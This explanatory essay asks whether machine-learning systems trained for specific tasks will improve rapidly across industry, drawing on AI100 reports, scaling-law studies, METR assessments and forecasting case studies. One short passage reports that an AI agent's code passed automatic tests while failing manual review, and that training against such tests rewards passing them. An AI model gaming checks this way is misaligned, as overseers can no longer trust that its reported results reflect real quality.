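# Whether machines trained for specific tasks can be expected to improve rapidly across industry

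## The claim, its source and its premises

A task-trained system is a machine-learning system trained to do one defined task, such as finding scratches on metal parts or flagging suspicious card payments. Since the 2010s, researchers and economists have forecast that such systems will keep improving quickly as industry finds new uses for them. A clear early source of this forecast is *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 is a Stanford University project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. The first panel had seventeen members, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, and was asked to consider how AI was likely to influence a typical North American city by 2030.

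### What the 2016 panel wrote

The claim comes from three consecutive sentences in the panel's executive summary. The panel called the AI technologies of the day "highly tailored to particular tasks" and said that each application typically takes years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction". An application here means one task in one working setting, with its own data, equipment and standard of acceptable performance. The panel expected "substantial increases" in the use of AI in "similarly targeted applications", and named self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and treatment, and physical help for elderly people. It also expected AI and robots to reach industries that have trouble attracting young workers, including farming, food processing and factories.

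The summary contains no argument connecting its caution that every application takes years with its optimism that many more will follow. Both can be right if many teams work at once. If an application takes three years to build, a hundred teams finish about 33 a year and two hundred teams finish about 67, although no team has become any faster. This kind of growth depends on hiring and budgets. For the number of applications to grow faster than hiring and budgets, each new one has to be quicker to build than the last. The only hint of that in the summary is a remark that AI systems draw on "common research and technologies".

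The panel's sentence is also about how much people will use AI, and use can grow a great deal without the systems getting much better. The panel did expect better performance in some areas (it wrote of cars becoming better drivers than people), but the argument is usually shortened to the claim that specialised machines will improve rapidly, which goes further than the panel's sentence.

The panel itself concluded from this specialisation that "progress is uneven within and among the eight domains" it had studied, because each application needs years of work of its own. Its example of fast progress was transport, where a few key technologies had led to wide adoption very quickly, and it thought autonomous transport would soon be common. In health care, hospitals and personal devices were collecting far more useful data than before, but clinical applications had been slow to leave the laboratory.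 The panel expected the cost of reliable mechanical parts to limit commercial home robots to narrow uses "for the foreseeable future". It called the rate of progress in AI as a whole "patchy and unpredictable". Citing the 2016 panel for rapid improvement across industry overlooks that it expected such improvement in some industries and doubted it in others.

### Two later versions

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who had sat on the 2016 panel, and Andrew McAfee wrote a fuller version of the optimistic half of the claim in *The Business of Artificial Intelligence*. They called machine learning the most important general-purpose technology of the era. Economists use that term for inventions such as the steam engine and electricity, which are used in many industries and lead to further inventions in each. The internal combustion engine, for example, led to cars and lawnmowers, and then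 to out-of-town shops and suburbs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected machine learning to do something similar in manufacturing, retailing, finance, law and "virtually every other industry" over the following decade. They thought the technology was ready and that the bottleneck was management, implementation and "business imagination".

Calling machine learning a general-purpose technology is weak support for the claim that it will keep improving, because continuous improvement is part of the definition. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, an OECD analysis used three tests for such a technology: it spreads across sectors, it keeps improving, and it leads to further innovation. Anyone who classes machine learning with steam and electricity has therefore already accepted most of what the argument was meant to establish. The historical comparison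 is a reason to look for continued improvement, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

A third statement comes from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) judged that rapid technical progress was "likely to continue in the near term" because companies and governments were putting more resources into research and development. It added that experts agree there is considerable uncertainty about which capabilities will arrive, and when.

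The National Academies' forecast is carefully worded, but it is easy to infer too much from it. It covers the near term, and most of the progress that the National Academies had just described came from general models, which are trained on broad data before anyone decides which tasks they will do. A forecast that the field will advance because spending is rising gives a manufacturer little basis for predicting whether the inspection system on its own production line will be better next year.

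### How a machine learns to inspect metal parts

A factory that stamps steel brackets might want a camera to pick out the scratched ones. Experienced inspectors cannot fully explain how they tell a scratch from a smear of oil, so an engineer would struggle to write rules for the camera, such as "reject any bracket with a bright line longer than three millimetres". Brynjolfsson and McAfee connect this difficulty with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A machine-learning system avoids the difficulty by working from examples.

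The factory photographs 10,000 brackets, and an inspector labels each photograph "scratched" or "sound". The system is a neural network, a web of small calculating units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a program feeds it a photograph, compares its answer with the inspector's label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the answer closer to the label. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. The National Academies point out that practical networks often have millions of parameters, and that training them takes a great deal of computation, while running a trained network on one new example takes little. They give a similar medical case, in which researchers trained a network on more than 100,000 labelled images to tell cancerous skin blemishes from harmless ones.

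A network can score well on its own training photographs by memorising them, so the factory holds back some photographs, say 2,000 of the 10,000, as a test set and never trains on them. If the system gets 40 of the 2,000 wrong, its error rate is 2 per cent and its accuracy is 98 per cent. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that many research groups use to compare their systems. One benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s was ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs.

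A single error rate can mislead even when it is measured honestly. Suppose the line makes 10,000 brackets a day and 100 of them are scratched. A camera system that catches 90 of the scratched brackets and wrongly rejects 99 of the 9,900 sound ones makes 109 mistakes, an error rate of 1.09 per cent. A broken system that passes every bracket makes 100 mistakes, so it has a lower error rate of 1 per cent. A factory manager would want to know the share of scratched parts that get through, the share of good parts that are rejected, and the cost of each kind of mistake.

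The factory can now also build the inspector by fine-tuning, which means taking a general model that has already learned from an enormous range of material (the National Academies use the term "foundation model") and training it further on photographs of the factory's own brackets. Labels are expensive because a person has to supply every one, and the National Academies describe ImageNet, with its roughly one million hand-labelled images, as a very significant undertaking. Developers of language models, by contrast, train on web text that nobody has to label, and the National Academies put the training material for the systems behind ChatGPT at about a million times the size of ImageNet. Fine-tuning lets the factory use the general model's earlier training and pay only for the last, specialised step.

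### Five things "improve" can mean

Suppose the supplier of the bracket camera announces that this year's version is better. This could mean that it is more accurate, with its error rate on the test set down from 2 per cent to 1. It could mean that the camera is more reliable, in that a larger share of its attempts at work succeed without human help. For example, it may now get through a whole shift without a technician stepping in to clean a lens or overrule a decision. The camera may also handle a wider range of conditions, such as a duller grade of steel or low winter sun through the factory windows, or it may do the same work at a lower cost. Or the supplier may only mean that fifty factories now have the camera, up from five last year.

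People who forecast rapid improvement often slide from one of these to another, but one can improve without the others. ImageNet is the standard example. By Brynjolfsson and McAfee's figures, the best systems' error rate on it fell from above 30 per cent in 2010 to about 4 per cent in 2016, which they put at or better than human level. In the same article they warn that success on ImageNet doesn't always carry over "in the wild", where the light, camera angle and resolution may be different. Accuracy rose steeply, but the range of conditions in which the systems worked lagged behind. The bracket factory would meet the same problem on a small scale if it moved its camera to a second line where the lamp hangs on the other side.

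Technical ability, cost and the number of installations can change separately, as AI100's 2016 account of home robots shows. The AI100 panel expected better chips, cheap three-dimensional sensors and advances in speech understanding to make future robots more useful. It still expected them to sell only for narrow uses, because better speech recognition does not make a dependable mechanical arm cheap. Installations can also grow without any technical improvement. If the price of cameras halves, a supplier may install ten times as many inspection systems without reducing their error rate.

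Something similar has happened among the leading general models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), shows that benchmark scores rose in 2025 across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics. The leading models had also become so similar in performance that competition was moving toward "cost, reliability, and real-world usefulness". That developers could still compete on these qualities suggests that higher scores had not automatically brought them.

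### What "rapid" is measured against

To call an improvement rapid, a forecaster needs a quantity to measure, a period and something to compare with. The choice of quantity alone can make the same progress look modest or dramatic. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the best systems rose from about 70 per cent to about 96 per cent in six years, a gain of a little over a third. Over the same period their error rate fell more than sevenfold, halving roughly every two years. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is usually more informative for a factory, because mistakes cost it money. A reader who finds one figure in one source and the other in another may think the sources disagree.

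The period over which a system improved matters just as much as the size of the improvement, but writers sometimes leave it out. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the error rate of speech recognition fell from 8.5 to 4.9 per cent in about a year, starting in the summer of 2016, so a rate of improvement can be calculated. They also report that vision systems of the kind used in self-driving cars once made a mistake in identifying a pedestrian as often as once in 30 frames, and now do so less than once in 30 million. At about 30 frames a second, this millionfold improvement takes the systems from one mistake every second to fewer than one in eleven days of continuous filming. But they give no starting date for it, so nobody can calculate from these figures how fast the systems were improving.

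Brynjolfsson and McAfee sensibly propose comparing a machine with the best available alternative, never with perfection. At the bracket factory the alternative is probably a person. Suppose human inspectors miss 10 scratched brackets in every 100. A camera that improves from missing 40 to missing 20 still gives the factory no reason to replace anybody, while a much smaller improvement, from 11 to 9, makes the camera worth buying if the price is right. More generally, Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that systems are much more likely to spread quickly once they surpass human performance at a task. A sudden wave of installations is therefore weak evidence of a sudden technical advance, because slow, steady improvement will produce the same wave when it crosses the human level.

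The cost of improvement also matters. The National Academies expected progress to continue as spending rises. If the same reduction in error takes twice as much money each year, progress per year looks steady while progress per dollar halves annually. A government that funds research may care mostly about progress per year, but a firm deciding whether to build one more inspection system has to care about progress per dollar.

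### The argument in numbered form

None of the three sources sets the argument out step by step. Put together, and with the gaps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. More data, more computing and better methods improve task-trained systems.
2. Industrial use supplies more data, more computing and better methods, or the money to obtain them.
3. Progress carries over between applications, so that work done for one of them improves others.
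4. New applications worth building keep appearing.
5. Measured gains are gains at work: when a system does better on tests, it does better in the factory, the clinic or the office.

*Conclusion:* task-trained systems will improve rapidly across industry.

The word "rapidly" adds the assumption that past rates of improvement will continue. All five premises could be true without it. Suppose the bracket camera's error rate falls over successive years from 8 per cent to 4, then to 3, then to 2.7. More data is helping, customers are supplying it, and every gain shows up on the factory floor, but nobody would call the last step rapid. The premises support an expectation of improvement, but expecting it to be rapid also depends on the historical record and a judgement that the future will resemble it. The panel that issued the 2016 forecast had itself called that record patchy.

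The first two premises form a loop. A better camera attracts more factories, those factories produce more photographs and revenue, and the supplier uses both to train a better camera. Feedback from use is improvement through data, corrections or money from a system already at work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe a start-up, WorkFusion, whose software runs in the background while office staff process invoices, uses their work as training data, and takes over the sorting once its confidence is high enough. They support the first premise by contrasting deep learning, which uses large neural networks, with older methods, which stopped benefiting from extra data after a certain point. They attribute to the researcher Andrew Ng the view that deep networks do not seem to level off in this way.

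The third premise extends the claim from single products to industry. Without it, a bracket inspector, an invoice reader and a fraud detector might each improve in a loop of its own, and every new application would start from nothing. This is also the premise that the optimists' own texts support least. AI100 wrote of "unique construction" for each application, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that machine-learning systems are trained for specific tasks and that "typically their knowledge does not generalize". Neither text rules the premise out, however. The 2016 AI100 panel observed that deep learning algorithms apply widely to pattern recognition, so a method can carry over even where what a system has learned from its data does not. Measurement is needed to determine how much of the improvement in a new application comes from shared methods and how much from newly collected local data.

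On the fourth premise, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2017 that most of the big opportunities were still untapped. The important words in the premise are "worth building". Machines could in principle learn plenty of tasks, but if each task takes years of specialised work, the resulting machine has to earn back the cost of that work. A factory with one small production line may never be able to afford its own machine inspector, however good the technology becomes.

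The fifth premise connects the evidence to the conclusion, since most of the evidence for rapid improvement consists of test results. The National Academies caution that benchmark questions may appear almost word for word in the web text that developers use for training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. They treat reliability as a separate, unsolved problem. General models produce inaccurate statements persuasively and without warning, which limits their use in high-stakes decisions such as clinical ones.

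How much each premise matters depends on the version of the claim. Someone who rejects the third can still hold that inspection systems will improve quickly in industries large enough to sustain their own improvement loop. Without the second, the claim becomes a forecast that research laboratories will produce the improvement and industry will merely receive it. Without the fifth, it is only a forecast about test scores, which matter little to manufacturers.

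### General-purpose tools in 2026

In 2016 the AI100 panel wrote that none of the approaches it had considered suggested that a "general purpose" AI currently existed. The study's third panel published its report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, said in a statement released with the report that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

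The panel credits the chief advances in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to scaling, which means building systems with ever more computing and data. This is a very strong form of the first premise, but applied to a different sort of machine. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, reports that the panel also found that scaling is running into limits on both computing and data, and that developers are turning to reasoning and to computing that a model uses while it works on an answer. The panel was bolder about the pace of change than its 2016 predecessor, though it kept a condition. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main findings. The last is that the pace of the previous five years was unprecedented, that few people had predicted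 it, and that the next five should surprise us as much "if the current pace is sustained". Wooldridge was to discuss why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go, in a talk on the findings announced in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026).

Although AI was in wide use, according to Constantin the panel found no sign of its economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that AI was "not yet paying its way". The distinction between more installations and other kinds of improvement therefore matters for general models too.

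To see how the change affects the claim about specialised machines, suppose the bracket factory drops the inspection system that a supplier spent three years building, and instead fine-tunes a general model on a few hundred photographs. Its inspections may then improve whenever a developer elsewhere releases a better model, whether or not any bracket factory has contributed data, corrections or money. The conclusion of the 2016 argument would hold, because machines doing specific tasks would have improved quickly, but the reasons given for it (years of focused work on each task, and industrial use that feeds back into the system) would explain little of the improvement. It is unclear whether the forecast would still be about machines trained for specific tasks, or about general models that people happen to use for them.

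## How data, computing and better methods improve a trained system

If the bracket factory doubles its collection of labelled photographs, its camera will usually make fewer mistakes. Few people would dispute this version of the first premise. A forecaster also needs to know how many fewer mistakes to expect, and whether the next doubling will help as much as the last. In the best-known measurements, each doubling removes about the same fraction of the remaining error, so each further improvement takes more data than the one before.

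### The learning curve

A learning curve is the relation between a system's error and the amount of data or computing that goes into its training. A short formula describes many such curves well:

error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples, such as labelled photographs, and error(n) is the system's error on new cases after training on n examples. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and is lower for an easier task or a better-designed system. The exponent b sets the steepness, or how quickly the error falls as examples are added. The constant c is the error floor, the error that remains however much data of the same kind the factory adds.

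When c is zero, the formula is a power law. Multiplying the number of examples by ten then cuts the error by the same proportion whether the factory starts with a thousand photographs or a million. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples, which is about 7.2 times as many when b is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as many when b is 0.07. A factory with 10,000 photographs would therefore need about 72,000 if b were 0.35 and about 200 million if b were 0.07.

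These two exponents are the ends of the range that Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu found for real tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They tested translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text), image classification and speech recognition. In each area they took one or more of the best network designs of the time and drew samples from a large, shuffled training collection, each about twice the size of the one before. They trained networks of various sizes on every sample, kept the size that did best, and scored it on examples that no network had trained on. The experiments took roughly fifty years of processor time, spread over many machines.

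Shuffling the data makes a small sample resemble the whole collection, so the curve shows only the effect of quantity. A factory that doubles its collection by photographing a second production line changes the kind of data as well as the amount, so the formula may not predict the result.

Errors fell as a power law of the amount of training data in all four areas. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5, at which halving the error takes four times the data, or 1, at which it takes twice the data. The measured curves were much flatter. The last column below applies the formula to the measured exponents and assumes no lower limit on the error.

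| Task | How the team counted error | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translating German to English | Wrong words or parts of words | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.0656 | about 39,000 times |

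The last two rows report cross-entropy, which measures how little probability a system gave to the word or character that actually came next, while the other rows count mistakes. The choice of measure affects the exponent even within one task. When Hestness and colleagues counted an image as correctly classified if the right label was among the network's five best guesses, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488, and halving the error took only about four times the data.

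The curves are also flat at first. With fewer than about 25 images of each kind of object, the image networks did little better than chance. A small factory with a handful of photographs of each defect may therefore gain nothing from its first efforts, unless it starts from a model already trained on other images.

### Where more data stops helping

Hestness and colleagues confirmed an error floor on toy problems but did not reach one on any of their real tasks. They still expected most real applications to have one, because some cases cannot be predicted from the available information and some labels are wrong. In the bracket factory, a few scratches may be too fine for the camera to resolve, and two inspectors may disagree about whether a faint line counts as a scratch. Another million photographs from the same camera, labelled by the same inspectors, would not fix either problem.

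Suppose the camera has an error of 4 per cent with 10,000 photographs, a floor of 1 per cent and an exponent of 0.35. More data can remove only the 3 points above the floor. To halve the error to 2 per cent, the factory has to cut those 3 points to 1, which takes about 230,000 photographs instead of the 72,000 needed without a floor. Reaching 1.5 per cent takes about 1.7 million. Reaching 1.1 per cent takes about 166 million, or 45 years of output from a line that makes 10,000 brackets a day. More photographs alone will never bring the error down to 1 per cent, but a sharper lens might, because it changes what the data contain and so can lower the floor.

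Even without a floor, the formula implies that steady improvement requires inputs that grow exponentially, or a change of method. The best ImageNet systems halved their error about every two years between 2010 and 2016. To match that pace by adding photographs, at the favourable exponent of 0.35, the factory would have to multiply its collection by 2.7 every year. After ten years it would need 20,000 times as many photographs as it started with.

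More data also requires more computing, because a network that is too small stops improving however much data is added. In the speech experiments, nearly 12,000 hours of recordings were available, but a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. In the word-prediction experiments, ten times as much text required a network about five times as large. If the computing per example grows in proportion to the network, training on ten times as much text takes about fifty times as much computing and lowers the error by 14 per cent.

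Such calculations are easier for a whole family of networks than for one product. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) argued that earlier studies showed that power laws exist but gave engineers no way to predict how a specified model would perform. It therefore modelled error as a function of both data and network size. Engineers still have to measure the curve for their own task, because no theory gives the exponent in advance.

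### What better methods add

Better methods can lower the whole curve. Hestness and colleagues compared two quite different network designs for predicting words and found that their curves were almost equally steep. In the character experiments, they changed the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training, and the error fell by about 5 per cent at every amount of data. This change made a smaller in the formula but hardly affected b.

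The value of a 5 per cent reduction depends on how flat the curve is. On the character task, a developer who kept the old procedure would have needed about 70 per cent more text to match it. On a task with an exponent of 0.35, the developer would have needed only about 16 per cent more data. Better methods are therefore most valuable on tasks where extra data helps least, which helps to explain why developers of language models put so much effort into them.

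In the ImageNet competition, error fell from 30 to 4 per cent, although researchers had roughly a million labelled images throughout. Achieving this with more data alone would have taken about 60 times as many images, even if error had fallen as steeply with added data as it ever did in the Baidu experiments. Most of the fall must therefore have come from better network designs and the computing to run them.

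A better method lowers the error curve once but leaves it as steep as before. For progress to continue at the same rate, researchers have to keep finding new methods, and the Baidu team was wary of counting on that. They wrote that advances in network design often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and they had found nothing that made the curve steeper.

More recent evidence suggests that a change of method can speed up a whole field for a while. To test whether general models had begun to improve faster, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The test doesn't separate the effect of the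 new method from that of the extra computing that developers were buying at the same time.

### Trial and error against an automatic check

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, a general technique for learning by trial and error. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing software that has to pass a set of tests. The model produces, say, twenty attempts, and the program checks each one. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. Developers repeat this over many thousands of problems.

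Labelled data limits training less when a model's attempts can be graded automatically. An inspector has to look at every bracket photograph, but software tests can grade attempts without supervision, so the developer uses computing instead of people's time to produce training material. The model can also find solutions that no person has written down, so errors in human worked examples do not limit how accurate it can become. Some attempts still have to succeed, because if all twenty fail, the procedure has nothing to reinforce.

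This gives a good reason to expect faster improvement on tasks with checkable results, and progress in software is consistent with that. *METR Time Horizons* discusses a measure of a model's ability based on how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, that length doubled about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in the original estimate. According to the analysis, the measure covers only coding tasks, and AI companies focus more on coding than on other work. Progress may be fast because code is easy to check, because it is valuable to these companies, or because their staff know it well.

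An automatic check of a system's output seems to help a great deal, but a field can evidently change quickly without one. According to Smith's list of its main findings, the 2026 AI100 panel named the creative industries, along with mathematics and software development, as fields that AI is already transforming, yet no program can check whether an illustration is any good.

Training of this kind improves whatever the check measures. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Training a model only against those tests would make it better at passing them, but would not necessarily improve the qualities reviewers care about.

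Trial and error would do little to improve the bracket camera. To grade the camera's answers automatically, the factory would need a program that could already detect scratched brackets, and if it had one, it would use that program on the line instead. Trial and error suits industrial tasks in which a proposed answer is much easier to check than to find, such as production scheduling, where a simulation can show whether every order would leave on time.

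### Two readings of progress in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR's evaluators access to internal data for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators reviewed benchmark scores, the computing used for training, staff numbers and the company's use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

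This measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When the evaluators included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

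*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the current acceleration. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, AI is now speeding up the improvement of methods, which the Baidu team had thought the least dependable part of the process. People still choose the direction of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as able to match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but with large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

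Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue this. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. The one-sentence summary in AP (2026) omits this qualification and says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

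The 2026 AI100 panel found that scaling is running into limits, in apparent contrast to the METR assessment five days earlier. Constantin reports that new, high-quality data are in short supply, and that the panel expects the next phase to rely partly on smarter algorithms and smaller models.

The two findings are compatible, because the panel described one source of improvement across the whole field, while METR estimated the rate of improvement from all sources at one company, on one type of task. The panel's worry follows from the flat curves for language. If ten times as much text lowers the error by 14 per cent, a developer who has already used most of the good text on the web has little to gain from looking for the rest. An acceleration that owes little to extra computing is also roughly what one would expect if the smarter algorithms the panel mentioned had begun to arrive. Outsiders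 can only partly inspect METR's measurement, and the panel gave an expert judgement without estimating a rate.

Neither is very informative about a task-trained system in a factory, where data is scarce for a different reason. If one bracket in a hundred is scratched, collecting 1,000 examples of scratches means looking through 100,000 brackets. If the factory improves its presses and scratches become rarer, the camera system will have even fewer examples to learn from.

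### Hurricane forecasting

Weather forecasting is a fairer test of the first premise because it has a specialised system that improved quickly. Tom Andersson, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2025) that he became interested in weather models after hearing experts say that, despite rapid progress in AI forecasting, the models were not yet reliable enough to predict storm intensity in practice. In June 2025 the company launched an experimental model for tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes.

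Google trained its model on two collections of data, according to *Google's AI model just nailed the forecast for the strongest Atlantic storm*. One was a database of the tracks, intensity and size of hurricanes. The other was a reconstruction of decades of past weather, which meteorologists make by running a modern weather model over old measurements to fill the gaps and put the data into one consistent format. The trained model generates up to 50 scenarios for a storm, as far as fifteen days ahead. In the company's internal tests, its five-day predictions of a storm's position were on average 140 kilometres closer to the true position than those of the leading European system, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind AI Cyclone Model Enters National Hurricane Center's Operational Workflow*. It also beat a model from the US weather agency on intensity, long a weak point. Particle.news adds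 that the US National Hurricane Center began using the model in its forecasting during the 2025 season, alongside traditional physics-based systems.

The peer-reviewed results appeared in *Nature* in August 2026 as *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), with co-authors from the National Hurricane Center. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the model gives an extra day of warning, because its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this with roughly a decade of progress in meteorology.

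Weather forecasts had been improving slowly for a long time, and then a new method delivered about ten years' worth of gains at once. This looks like a downward shift in the learning curve. It gives no reason to expect another decade's worth of gains next year, because the archive of past weather grows by only one year every year.

Several conditions made the jump possible. The archive was long and uniform, and public agencies had already paid for it. Developers can check each forecast within days against where the storm went, so nobody has to label data by hand. Strong rival systems gave the developers a clear benchmark, and specialists at the hurricane centre knew which errors mattered. The physics of the atmosphere is the same for every customer, so one model can serve them all.

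Some industrial tasks come close to this. An electricity company that forecasts demand has years of meter readings and learns within hours how far off each forecast was. A retailer can compare its forecasts with actual sales every evening, although when a product runs out, it can't tell how much more it could have sold. Other tasks don't meet one or more of the conditions. Criminals change their methods in response to a fraud detector, so its training data goes out of date. When a system warns that a bearing is about to fail, a mechanic replaces the bearing, and nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

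The hurricane model is therefore a much better precedent for forecasting measurable quantities than for inspection, maintenance or diagnosis. The bracket factory has to build its own archive, and it may never learn of the camera's most serious mistakes. A scratched bracket that passes inspection goes to a customer, who may paint over the scratch or throw the bracket away without telling the factory.

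## Whether use in industry makes systems better

The second premise is about systems that improve because people use them. Google's hurricane model did not become good this way. It learned from an archive that public agencies had spent decades building, so it was already good before any forecaster relied on it. Many companies collect useful data from their customers, but it is harder to show that this data improves a product quickly, because each step between a customer's use and a better product can fail, and because a system that already works well makes few mistakes to learn from.

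### From one installation to the next version

Suppose the supplier of the bracket camera installs it in a new factory. Within a week the camera photographs brackets that look unlike any in its training set, perhaps because this factory uses a different oil. Someone has to save the new photographs and label them. The supplier then adds them to the training set, retrains the network, checks that the new version is no worse at anything the old one did well, and sends it out. The camera makes fewer mistakes, so other factories hear about it and buy one, and their brackets provide more unfamiliar cases to train on.

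The supplier may never get the photographs, since a maker of parts for fighter jets or unreleased phones is unlikely to share pictures of them. The photographs it does get need labels, and an inspector's time costs as much for the fiftieth customer as for the first. The supplier could use the camera's own results as free labels, but the next version would learn to repeat the current one's mistakes. Retraining also costs money, and the supplier has to test each new version under each customer's conditions. A better camera may still not attract new customers if they can't tell that it is better.

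Labels from use also cover false alarms better than missed defects. When the camera rejects a bracket, a worker usually looks at it, so the factory soon learns about false alarms. Nobody looks at the brackets that pass, and finding a missed scratch among them takes more inspection as the camera improves. In the earlier example, the camera caught 90 of the day's 100 scratched brackets and passed about 9,800 brackets, including the 10 scratched ones it missed. An inspector who re-examines 100 passed brackets a day will find a missed scratch about once every ten days. If the camera improves and misses only 5 a day, the inspector will find one about every twenty days.

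Even if every step works, improvement can be slow. At the favourable exponent from the Baidu experiments, 0.35, doubling the data cuts the error by about a fifth. With a fixed number of customers and no error floor, the supplier has to collect data for about seven times as long to halve the error. If every 1 per cent cut in the error brings in 1 per cent more use, the supplier has to collect for only 3.6 times as long, but each halving still takes longer than the one before. For the error to fall by the same percentage every year, each 1 per cent cut would have to bring in nearly 3 per cent more use. Customers may respond that strongly for a while, when a product first becomes good enough to buy, but they are unlikely to do so indefinitely.

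### More products or longer histories

Sales forecasting avoids the labelling problem, because each week's sales show how wrong the forecast was. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's private sales records to measure how much extra data improved its forecasts. A retailer's data can grow because it sells more products or because it has sold the same products for longer, and they measured the two effects separately. With N products and T periods of sales history, theory suggested that the relative error would shrink in line with

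1/√N + 1/√T

so that both kinds of growth would help, but less and less. In practice Amazon's forecasts improved as products built up longer histories, while the effect of adding products was "essentially flat".

The formula may explain this. Suppose a retailer has 10,000 products with 25 weeks of history each, and the two terms carry equal weight. The first term is then 0.01 and the second is 0.2. Quadrupling the number of products lowers the total from 0.21 to 0.205, a change too small to notice, while quadrupling the length of the histories lowers it to 0.11. A large retailer may already have most of the benefit that more products can bring.

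This counts against the idea that forecasts improve rapidly as a business grows. Amazon can add thousands of products in a month, but however much it spends, it has to wait for a second year of sales data on a product it launched last spring. The working paper behind the article also found that forecasts had improved over the years for reasons other than the amount of data, and attributed this to new models and better technology. These results cover one task at one company, and they may understate what a small retailer would gain from growing if Amazon already had a great deal of data at the start.

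### Learning from one customer or from all of them

For the bracket supplier, a lot depends on whether a photograph from one factory helps the camera in another. Economists have a model that separates the two cases. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users, as when every driver's data improves Google Maps for all drivers, from learning within a user, as when a Nest thermostat gets to know one household's preferences. They write the value of a firm's product to a customer as

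value = s + f(min(N, N*))

where s is what the product is worth before any learning and N is the amount of past use the firm has learned from. The function f turns use into extra value. N* is the point beyond which more use adds nothing, although Hagiu and Wright also extend their results to learning that never stops.

With learning across users, N is everybody's past use, and a firm that wins the market once goes on winning it because its advantage grows. With learning within a user, N is only that customer's own past use. A customer who switches to a rival has to start again, so customers tend to stay, but the firm has nothing extra to offer a new one. If photographs from each of fifty similar factories improve the camera for all of them, the bracket supplier has fifty times as much data as one factory would provide, and at an exponent of 0.35 its error would be about a quarter as high.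 If photographs help only the factory they came from, the supplier's fiftieth customer gets a camera no better than its first customer got. Amazon's forecasts seem closer to this second case, since a product's own history helped and data on other products hardly did.

In the model, the firm with the most data today doesn't always win. Suppose an established product is worth 10 and can gain up to 5 from learning, while a newcomer's is worth 9 and can gain up to 8. Once both have learned all they can, the newcomer is ahead by 2 every year. If profit next year is valued at 90 per cent of the same profit this year, that lead is worth 20 in today's terms, so the newcomer may be willing to sell at a loss while it catches up.

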